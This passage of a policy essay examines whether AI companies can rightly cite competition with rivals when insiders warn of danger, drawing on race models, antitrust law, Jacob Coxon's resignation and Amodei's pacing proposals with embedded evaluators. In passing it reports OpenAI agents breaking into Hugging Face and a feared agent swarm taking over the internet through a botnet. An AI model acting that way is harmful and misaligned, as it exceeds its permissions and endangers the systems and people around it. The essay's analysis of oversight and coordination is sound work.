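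Outside reactions were mixed. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should still hold the company accountable for breaking a promise. The researcher known as davidad said racing had become the right move in 2026 because voluntary commitments could no longer plausibly lead to an international agreement. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of extinction from AI, said he had never believed the policy.

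thezvi worried that Anthropic could now use its rivals' conduct as an excuse to continue at almost any level of risk. He promised to say publicly that he was wrong if the company ever paused for an extended period at a significant cost to itself. This is a fair test, although a company that never faced a serious enough danger would fail it too.

Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, began with a rather negative view and became more positive. They thought it better to admit a constraint than to leave in place a promise the company would not honour, and they valued the new Risk Reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. But they feared that other developers would copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency. They also argued that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation.

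Anthropic has since partly answered that last criticism. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), its chief executive, Amodei, called for mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models and for government power to block unsafe ones. Such a law would weaken the competition argument among American companies, because a careless rival could not simply release its model. It would have less effect on development inside companies, where much of the race takes place.

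Anthropic's position on stopping alone did not change. According to Quartz (2026), the company argued in a report that month, *When AI builds itself*, that a pause by one developer would change who was in the lead without producing the wider deliberation that was needed. A credible slowdown would need several leading developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on one another.

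### The argument at other companies

In April 2025, OpenAI added an exception to its Preparedness Framework that lets it relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The exception resembles Anthropic's old one more than Anthropic's new policy, since strict safeguards remain the default.

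Google DeepMind is closer to Anthropic's new position. In the 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it presented its safeguards as recommendations for the industry and warned that whether it adopted them might depend on whether other developers did. Semafor reported that the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic had both suggested that no company could slow development without help from regulators.

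### Direct replies to insiders

These statements are all general, and companies seem to cite competition with rivals much less when they publicly answer a particular insider. They did not cite it in their replies to Leike, Zoë Hitzig, Mrinank Sharma, Shane Jones, the *Right to Warn* signatories or the employees who complained about GPT-4o's safety tests, at least in the parts that reporters quoted.

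In the closest documented case, OpenAI executives privately answered the two employees' e-mails about weak security by citing the release schedule. Competition may well explain that schedule, but the executives did not mention it in the reported reply.

More often, in two of the accounts considered here, insiders attribute the argument to management. In one, OpenAI and Anthropic staff complain that managers put the race ahead of safety. In the other, Jacob Coxon said of Anthropic's leaders when he resigned, "They believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves" (quoted in The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’*, 2026). Coxon's account is credible because it closely matches what Anthropic has published.

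These counts are small and come from famous cases, so they cannot show how often managers use the argument in meetings. Spokespeople also have a reason to avoid it in public, because telling a reporter that a rival would be worse comes close to admitting that the insider is right about the danger.

### Why proving the danger is not enough

When a company denies a danger, an insider can respond with evidence that the danger exists. That evidence is much less useful when the company appeals to competition, because the company is then comparing the danger of its own work with the danger of rivals getting ahead.

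Suppose an insider persuades managers that their plans carry a 10% risk of catastrophe. The managers reply that if they stopped, a rival would take the lead and the risk would be 12%. The insider then finds better evidence, and everyone agrees that the risk from the company's plans is 20%. If the rival's plans are still 1.2 times as dangerous, they carry a 24% risk. Stopping now appears to add four percentage points of risk instead of two, so the stronger warning has strengthened the case for continuing.

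To change the managers' minds, the insider would need evidence that the rival is at least as careful, for example, or that it would slow down too. But insiders know far more about their own company than about its competitors, and asking a competitor's staff about their safeguards may break confidentiality rules. Before OpenAI dismissed him, Mikita Balesni worked on commitments between AI companies, and this kind of work could produce such evidence.

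Some employees have responded by asking for a coordinated slowdown instead. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, told colleagues and the public that "we must coordinate to slow down the race", according to Axios. Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies who signed the *Pacing the Frontier* statement, which asks the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. A company cannot reject this request merely by saying that it would lose by stopping alone, because the employees are not asking for that.

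## Whether the competition argument holds

Managers who appeal to competition say that a rival would do more harm in the lead than their own company would. Even if that is true, it may be a poor reason to stay in the race, because a company's presence also changes how careful its rivals are. Formal models help separate the effect of who leads from the effect on rivals' caution.

### A race in which safety costs speed

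The best-known model of an AI race is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Precautions slow a team down, and only the winner's precautions matter.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n | The number of teams |
| c | A team's capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ |
| µ | The highest possible capability; when it is large, skill matters more than cutting corners |
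| s | A team's safety level, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety) |
| c − s | A team's score; the highest score wins |
| e | Enmity, from 0 (a team does not mind who succeeds) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster) |
| Δ | The leader's capability minus the second team's |

The winner builds a safe AI with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0.

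Suppose there are two teams, and each knows the other's capability. The leader's safety level follows in four steps:

1. If the follower lets the leader win, the follower can expect s(1 − e). The leader succeeds with probability s, and the follower values that success at 1 − e.
2. To win instead, the follower needs the higher score. It starts Δ behind, so it has to cut its own safety below s − Δ. Winning is therefore worth at most s − Δ to it.
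3. The follower will not bother to compete if s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.
4. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing. It chooses s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is more than 1.

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster falls to 60%.

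The leader wins in both cases. The follower never builds anything, but without it the leader would choose complete safety and there would be no risk.

(Strictly, when e is below 1 this is the safest of several equilibria, meaning situations in which neither team gains by changing only its own choice. The follower could also threaten to take no precautions whatever, which would force the leader down to 0.2 even at an enmity of 0.5. But the follower would then be certain to cause a disaster if it did win, so the threat isn't very believable.)

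The model doesn't let companies leave the race, but that option is easy to add. If three companies have capabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3, and enmity is 1, the leader is 0.2 ahead, so the chance of disaster is 80%. If the leader drops out, the second company leads by 0.4 and the chance falls to 60%. If the second company drops out instead, the leader is 0.6 ahead and the chance falls to 40%.

If the third company instead has a capability of 0.6, the leader's exit leaves the new leader only 0.1 ahead and raises the chance of disaster to 90%, so the leader is right to stay. Whether the competition argument holds can therefore depend on how close the other companies are to each other. The argument is weakest for the company in second place, which can never raise the risk by leaving.

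That conclusion assumes that every company would be equally careful in the same position, but companies that use the argument deny this.

### Information and the number of teams

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that do not know even that. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 1:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
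|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

According to the paper's abstract, the danger grows the more teams know about their own and each other's capabilities. In the detailed results, complete ignorance is always safest, but more knowledge does not always increase the danger. At an enmity of 0.5, it is safer for all teams to know every team's capabilities than for each to know only its own.

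Adding teams usually raises the chance of disaster, but it can lower it when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With µ at 6 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that situation, and the most capable of five teams is rarely weak.

In the model, danger is close to its highest when many teams compete with small leads, and the AI industry looks more like that case. In March 2026 the White House official Ryan Baasch said there were at least five frontier labs and that one overtook another on some benchmark every week, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). Baasch called this a blessing, and it probably is for customers.

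Some experimental evidence supports the model's central idea. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a repeated game in which risky moves could get them ahead. They made more unsafe choices when behind and fewer when ahead, and they were more likely to play unsafely after their opponent had. These patterns come from exploratory analysis, and the players were not running companies, so I would treat the results as mild evidence at most.

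The model is heavily simplified. It has a single winner, and only the winner can cause a disaster, although OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face before any developer had won the race. Each increase in safety slows a team by the same amount, whereas some real safety work also improves the product. Armstrong and colleagues list further simplifications: every team has the same level of enmity, there is no uncertainty about how safe a system is, and teams choose once instead of reacting to each other over time. The percentages are therefore worthless as forecasts, but the findings that small leads, strong enmity and more rivals tend to raise the risk are more believable.

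### A race in which rivals can respond

Real companies can speed up or slow down at any time and watch what their rivals do. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-maximising firms that can do both. In the model, safety work advances at a fixed rate g, where 1 is the fastest that capabilities can grow. Once the leading firm's capabilities exceed what safety work can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

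Three other numbers matter. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. The effective hazard, λ, summarises how dangerous it is to race at full speed from the safety limit. Fudenberg and Koh found three cases:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race. Both earn more by racing than by pacing together, so neither would want an agreement.
- If λ lies between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing can be stable. Both firms would do better by pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to.
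- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing can be stable and all-out racing cannot. A leader gains by slowing down briefly even if its rival never does.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader slows down until its rival catches up. If the rival then keeps racing, the leader's expected profit is 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, 1.5% lower than the 0.3448 it would have expected had it never slowed. A calculation from the same example puts the leader's expected profit at about 0.370, a gain of 7%, if the rival agrees to slow down too once it has caught up. On these figures, slowing down is worth trying if the leader thinks the chance that its rival will join in is more than about one in six.

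The parameters are illustrative, so the one in six is not an estimate for Anthropic or OpenAI. But the example shows why "we would lose our lead" is an incomplete argument. A company also has to consider how much a temporary loss would matter and how likely its rivals are to respond.

Secrecy makes restraint harder. Fudenberg and Koh considered firms that see each other's capabilities only when a model is released. A longer delay before release lets a cheating firm build a bigger lead before its rival notices. At intermediate risk, restraint can collapse if the delay is long enough, even though both firms would have preferred restraint. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed embedded evaluators partly for this reason, calling them the key step for verifying any promise to slow down.

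This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 finding that information can be dangerous, but the two models give companies different ways to respond to it. In the 2013 model, a team that learns its rival is close can only cut its own precautions. In the 2026 model, a firm can make its restraint depend on its rival's, which requires seeing what the rival is doing.

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model care only about profit. Firms that also cared about harm to others would find it easier to slow down. On the other hand, the model treats the speed of safety research as fixed, so it cannot test the claim that a careful company at the frontier speeds up that research.

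### "If we stop, someone worse wins"

A simpler calculation gets at the company's actual choice. It needs four quantities:

- w, the chance that the company wins the race if it stays in
- p, the risk of catastrophe if the company wins
- q1, the risk if a rival wins while the company is competing with it
- q0, the risk if the company leaves and a rival wins

Staying lowers the total risk only if

q0 > w·p + (1 − w)·q1

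In an invented example, the company has a 40% chance of winning (w = 0.4) and would carry a 10% risk (p = 0.10), while a rival under pressure from the company would carry a 25% risk (q1 = 0.25). If the company stays, the total risk is 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.19.

If the risk is 19% with the company staying, the company should stay if the rival would carry a 20% risk on its own, but leave if the rival would carry 18%. A difference of two percentage points in the rival's risk, which nobody can measure, reverses the answer.

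In the second case, the company should leave even though the rival is still nearly twice as dangerous and "someone worse would win" is true. Rearranging the inequality shows that staying helps only if w(q1 − p), the benefit of sometimes beating a worse rival, is greater than q1 − q0, the harm of making that rival hurry. With these numbers the benefit is six percentage points, so staying is justified only if the company's presence adds less than that to the rival's risk. For a company with a 10% chance of winning, the limit would be 1.5 points.

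An insider can change the result by exposing a flaw that only the company has, such as a monitoring system that does not work, because that raises only p. If p is really 0.20, the risk if the company stays is 23%, and it should leave even if the rival would pose a 20% risk on its own.

The calculation also treats w and p as independent, which makes the company's case look stronger than it is. If precautions slow a company down, it can keep its 40% chance of winning only by staying about as fast as its rivals. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that those who abandon safety may win the race. Companies cite this danger as a reason to compete, but it is equally a reason to doubt that a careful company can win and stay careful.

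Instead of leaving, a company can delay one model by a few weeks, as Anthropic did in November 2026, or keep a model for internal use. The inequality also applies to those choices, with smaller differences on both sides.

### Objections to the premises

Companies usually begin by saying that somebody will build very powerful AI whatever they do. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, disagrees, arguing that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable because regulation changes what companies find profitable. In the companies' favour, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on AGI in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. This is fairly convincing evidence that AGI research would continue if one company left. But it is poor evidence that a rival would build very powerful AI just as soon,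 because we can infer little from the number of programmes about how many could afford to compete at the frontier.

Talking about a race may also help to cause one. In their 2018 paper *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that the language of a race is dangerous even if nobody is seriously racing, since it discourages cooperation and encourages others to hurry. In terms of the 2013 model, such talk raises enmity. A leader who believes that a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster has no reason to accept losing in order to reduce the risk of a disaster.

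In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh questioned whether China was really racing the United States to superintelligence, and warned that American claims about a race could bring one about. A company might reply that Beijing's intentions don't matter if Chinese developers are close behind. That is a reasonable point about commercial competition, but it is weaker when the company is using the prospect of Chinese domination to justify risks it would otherwise reject.

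The competition argument assumes that rivals are less careful, but all the labs say this about their rivals, and they can't all be right. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that each lab might think itself more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going. One company may well be the most careful, and its managers would be correct to say so, but outsiders should not give much weight to the statement alone, because the other companies would make it too.

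Askell, Brundage and Hadfield made a more constructive objection in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They described the race to the bottom on safety as a collective action problem, as Anthropic's policy now does, and looked for ways to make cooperation easier, including joint research and more openness to outside oversight. On this view, companies can partly fix the problem that the competition argument describes, and a company that uses the argument should be able to show what it has done to fix the problem.

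The last premise is that a company loses by slowing down alone. Critics dispute the companies' view that they are in a prisoner's dilemma, where racing is the better choice whatever the other side does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, identify this view as a central assumption of people who favour racing, and reject it. They argue that advocates may overestimate the benefits of winning, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

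In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue that the US and China face a trust dilemma instead. Each side would prefer that both hold back, and would race only if it expected the other to. Their main argument is that the assumptions used to justify a race are also reasons against it. If superintelligence would give its owner decisive military power, a race to build it would make war and loss of control of the system more likely, and would threaten democracy in the winning country.

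How persuasive this is depends on how likely each side thinks it is to win safely. A side that expects to win and keep control of the result may prefer winning to mutual restraint, and then there is no trust dilemma. Holden Karnofsky has said that some companies would see a rival's pause as an opportunity, which suggests that at least a few think this way. Better evidence about the danger could change their minds, which is one reason safety warnings matter even in a race.

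Fudenberg and Koh's results suggest that, when the risk is moderate, firms face something like a trust dilemma if they can see each other's work, but something closer to a prisoner's dilemma if they can hide their progress for long enough. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that racing itself encourages secrecy, so a race may gradually destroy the conditions for ending it.

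### The best case for staying

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei argues that the size of the risk from AI depends on the people who build it and the societies that govern it, and he rejects the idea that building it is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. When many organisations can build AI, a great deal depends on which safeguards they install, how carefully they train a model, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong.

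This is a good argument. The calculation above assumed that a company's presence makes its rivals less careful. But if the company publishes safety methods that rivals adopt, or persuades governments to require them, q1 could be lower than q0. Staying would then reduce the risk whatever the company's chance of winning, so long as it was no more dangerous than its rivals.

Events in September 2026 give the argument some support. On 12 September, Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, publicly agreed the same day. They probably would not have responded so quickly to the head of a company that had left the frontier years earlier.

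Amodei also defends Anthropic for not slowing down sooner. He writes that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how advanced systems go wrong. Current models are far more informative, and he thinks an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the danger. If so, time spent studying frontier models is more useful now than it was then, and a company that raced in 2023 could want to slow down in 2026 without contradicting itself.

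But the same essay contains evidence for the other side. Amodei writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI is helping to build its successors, including at Anthropic. Karpf notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race and was preparing to sell shares to the public while telling investors about a $30 trillion market. A careful company probably puts more pressure on its rivals by leading than by merely keeping up.

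The competition argument depends on how much Anthropic's presence sped up other developers, and there is no good way to measure that. The argument is more believable when a company gives up something valuable than when it only describes its influence. Employees are unusually well placed to see which the company is doing.

### How large the lead is

The competition argument should weaken as a company's lead grows, because a company with a long lead can wait without falling behind. But the argument's strength also depends on whether the rival is American or Chinese.

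Anthropic says democracies have a substantial lead in compute, which it calls the most important ingredient of frontier models. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's policy paper cites an analysis that puts the total computing capacity of Huawei, China's main chip designer, at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chinese developers have nevertheless stayed close to the frontier. Anthropic attributes this partly to smuggled chips and the use of American computing power through data centres in other countries.

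If that explanation is right, the US government can lengthen the lead by closing those routes. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic has a commercial interest in restricting its competitors' access to chips, but the reasoning is plausible. It is also in slight tension with the claim that American companies have no room to slow down, because if policy can protect their lead, they could use that lead to work on safety.

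However, American companies could use their lead over China to slow down only if they did so together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best American company is one month ahead of the next American company and six months ahead of the best Chinese developer. If it slows down alone, it can use one month before a competitor overtakes it. If all the American companies slow down equally, they can use nearly six. The frequent changes of leader that Baasch described suggest that the domestic lead is short. So fear of China is a fairly weak reason for American companies to refuse a joint slowdown of a few months, but a stronger reason to refuse one that lasts for years.

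### Whether competition law blocks an agreement

If slowing down alone is futile, the natural answer is to slow down together. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI are among the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), who want the tools to do that. But such an agreement between competitors may be illegal in the United States.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Felstead explains that courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, an approach called the rule of reason. But they condemn a few kinds of agreement without hearing any justification, and a joint pause looks a lot like one of these, an agreement between competitors to limit output.

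Even under the rule of reason, safety might not count as a defence. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act rests on the judgement that competition produces better results. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to an argument about catastrophic risks from AI, but a company's lawyers would still have to worry about years of litigation and triple damages.

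The legal risk of a coordinated pause depends on its design. Felstead considers a scheme by Alaga and Schuett in which a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then pause work on similar models. If each company decides for itself under public pressure, the legal risk is low because there is no agreement. A formal contract to pause is much riskier, and separate contracts with a shared auditor fall in between. The features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties for cheating, would also help a plaintiff prove an illegal agreement.

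So companies can legally stop alone, which they call pointless, but they risk legal action if they agree to stop together, which they say would help.

On 18 September, within a week of Amodei's essay, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging an illegal agreement to slow down. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint contains no leaked documents. It describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", with Amodei's essay as the offer.

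Amodei had written that the government would need to issue a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one, and the next day OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that its work with Google DeepMind and Anthropic had begun some weeks earlier. The plaintiffs cite Amodei's request as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's reply as evidence that they went ahead anyway.

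The complaint does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to any company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or even an exemption. The companies also have an obvious defence, because agreeing in public that the industry should slow down may fall well short of an agreement to do it. Whatever the court decides, the case gives other companies a reason to be cautious.

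Officials have shown little interest in an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption, because the combination could protect them from new competitors. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that he was giving a personal opinion. Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the companies as seeking a broad exemption, which differs from the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay.

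Outside critics share the suspicion. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, and one noted that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. But many of the experts wanted the government to explain what existing law allows. The Justice Department can review a proposed agreement and say in advance whether it would object, and the Federal Trade Commission can issue advisory opinions.

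The two agencies may issue such guidance. Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) reports that in February they opened a joint inquiry into new guidance on how competitors may work together. Guidance would make companies more comfortable sharing safety research or using a common auditor. It would probably not be enough for a formal pause, because it would not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, who can also sue.

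Felstead's cleanest solution is a law that requires every frontier developer to stop when its models cross defined thresholds. Companies obeying a law are not conspiring, so most of the antitrust problem would disappear. He considers such a law unlikely in the near term, but companies are free to lobby for one, and even the people suing them accept that.

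## When the company agrees with the warning

On 8 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it of gambling with people's lives. Within a day a senior safety researcher at the company had publicly agreed with him about the danger, and within a week its chief executive had said that he mostly agreed with Coxon. Unlike most insiders, Coxon did not have to prove that a danger existed before he could argue about what to do, so his case is a good test of how much a company changes once it accepts a warning.

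### Coxon's resignation

Coxon, 27, worked on pretraining, the stage in which an AI model learns from vast quantities of data. The Straits Times reported that he had done this for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he considered more cautious. He announced his resignation in seven posts on X and said he was leaving the industry. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, Huamani reported for the Associated Press.

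Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". By "self-improving superintelligence" he meant AI that exceeds human intelligence and can design and train its own successors with little human help. He said the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

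He also wrote that many executives and senior researchers chose sensible-sounding words for the press, but that he had heard the same people express fear in private. This was a limited disclosure. Outsiders could not have known what he heard, but he named nobody, and some industry leaders had already spoken publicly about human extinction.

Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Coxon had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he was worried about what it would do later: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He did not accuse the company of skipping a test or hiding a result. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that he called both companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they were under, not fake.

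Coxon is therefore calling the decision to keep building irresponsible, and an investigator could not settle that by checking records. He had also been at Anthropic for only four months, a short time to see how a company behaves under pressure.

He described Anthropic as a company where people understood the stakes well but were "locked in a race to get there first". He thought its efforts were genuine, but that no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses people without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. He told Mills that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead. This claim challenges one premise of the competition argument, that rivals would be much more dangerous in the lead.

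Coxon had little financial reason to exaggerate. Anthropic's staff must stay six months before their shares vest, and he gave his up by leaving two months early. He still owned OpenAI shares, which might have gained value from damage to Anthropic, but he made the same accusation against OpenAI. This is good evidence that he was sincere, though it doesn't show whether he was right.

### How Anthropic answered

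Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on getting AI systems to do what people intend) at Anthropic, replied on X that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He personally put the chance above 10% within the next decade, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (Deutscher, 2026).

Coxon wrote about the roughly four years left in the decade, and Hubinger about the next ten years. Spreading a 10% risk evenly over ten years gives roughly 4% by the end of 2030. Hubinger may well expect most of the risk to come early, but he did not say so in that post.

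Hubinger also agreed with Coxon more about the danger than about the company. He wrote that Anthropic was "trying its best", which is hard to reconcile with Coxon's claim that it was not acting responsibly. But he admitted that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that the company was not clearly on track to have one. He considered the risk from current models low.

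Hubinger's admission about the plan is more informative than the percentage. He is well placed to know whether Anthropic has a plan for the problem he works on, and he has good reason to present the company's progress favourably. A regulator or journalist could also follow up by asking what Anthropic has so far and what is missing.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI immediately replied to Huamani, and no formal company statement about Coxon appears to have followed. The closest thing to one is a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, quoted in a personal blog post, *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026): "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him".

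paddo concludes that the disagreement was never about the facts. That is roughly right about the danger. But Coxon and Amodei do disagree about one important fact, which is whether the world is safer with Anthropic in the race.

### The employees' request in July

Anthropic's leaders had accepted much of this argument before Coxon resigned. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier developers had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a public statement warning that AI capabilities might accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control them. According to the statement, "intense competitive pressure" discourages every company and country from slowing down alone.

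The signatories asked the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. They wanted governments and companies to be able to slow down, but they did not ask anyone to do so yet, and none of them promised to do anything.

This probably made it easier for senior people to sign. Amodei did, along with the Anthropic co-founders Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Chris Olah and Benjamin Mann. So did Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, who lead research at OpenAI; Jasjeet Sekhon, the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind; and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI. Jan Leike, who had resigned from OpenAI in 2024 complaining about its safety culture, signed as an Anthropic employee.

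Junior researchers run much less risk by signing a statement that their chief executive has also signed. Their signatures also become less informative, because outsiders cannot tell who is criticising the company and who is supporting its policy. A few signatories went further in personal comments. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily, before the government got involved.

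On the Sunday before Coxon resigned, Pachocki published his own warning, a blog post calling for "extreme caution" and urging governments to make international coordination on AI a top priority.

### Amodei's September essay

On 12 September, four days after the resignation, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly, so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Under his proposal, companies could continue training models but should take enough time to align and safeguard each one, and outsiders should confirm that they had.

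Amodei gave two reasons. One was that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the other was the Hugging Face incident. He thought that a swarm of agents as misaligned as OpenAI's but more capable could have caused catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He warned other companies against treating the incident as OpenAI's failure alone, since milder incidents had occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic.

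His plan had three steps:

1. Embedded evaluators. Every frontier developer admits a team of them. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished models.
2. Coordination among democracies. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
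3. Global coordination. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, regardless of what its rivals did. Embedded evaluators don't slow anyone down by themselves, so this step also put the least of Anthropic's lead at risk. But the other two steps depend on it for verification.

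The essay may not have been a reply to Coxon, whose resignation was not one of Amodei's two stated reasons. Amodei had signed the July statement weeks earlier, and METR had published its investigation of the Hugging Face incident in late August. Coxon attracted so much attention that it may have affected when Amodei published or how strongly he wrote, but there is no public evidence that it did.

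### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic acted on the promise fairly quickly. On 18 September it announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, which would test its models and their safeguards. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic concedes that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way of paying for them. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying Accenture itself, although it said that pooled or government funding would be better.

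Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving METR employee-like access and that METR would publish its results. Six METR employees received workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic kept the power to require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

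METR published two assessments on 5 November. The first, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), examined Anthropic's August account of the risk that AI will take over AI research. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models covered were low as of 15 July, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

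METR's public disagreement with its host on an important question is an encouraging sign for embedded evaluation. An insider saying the same thing alone would have had much more trouble persuading people.

The second assessment, of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, shows the limits of the arrangement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential details that might help other developers move faster.

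This is a legitimate reason, since publishing ways to speed up AI research would defeat the purpose of pacing. It could also be used as an excuse to remove something embarrassing. METR had some protection against that because it could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, reveal that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. Readers can therefore trust the conclusions about as much as they trust METR, but they cannot check most of the reasoning.

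### The November essay and the training delay

Amodei published a sequel on 30 November, less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, lists the sequel's five principles for legislation: compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and pacing of frontier AI development as a whole.

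The speed limit would be a waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve the next one. Amodei also considered pacing AI development more broadly by limiting the computing power companies use for AI research. He preferred to let the government block the training or deployment of models whose safeguards had not kept up, because this would give companies a reason to build safer technology.

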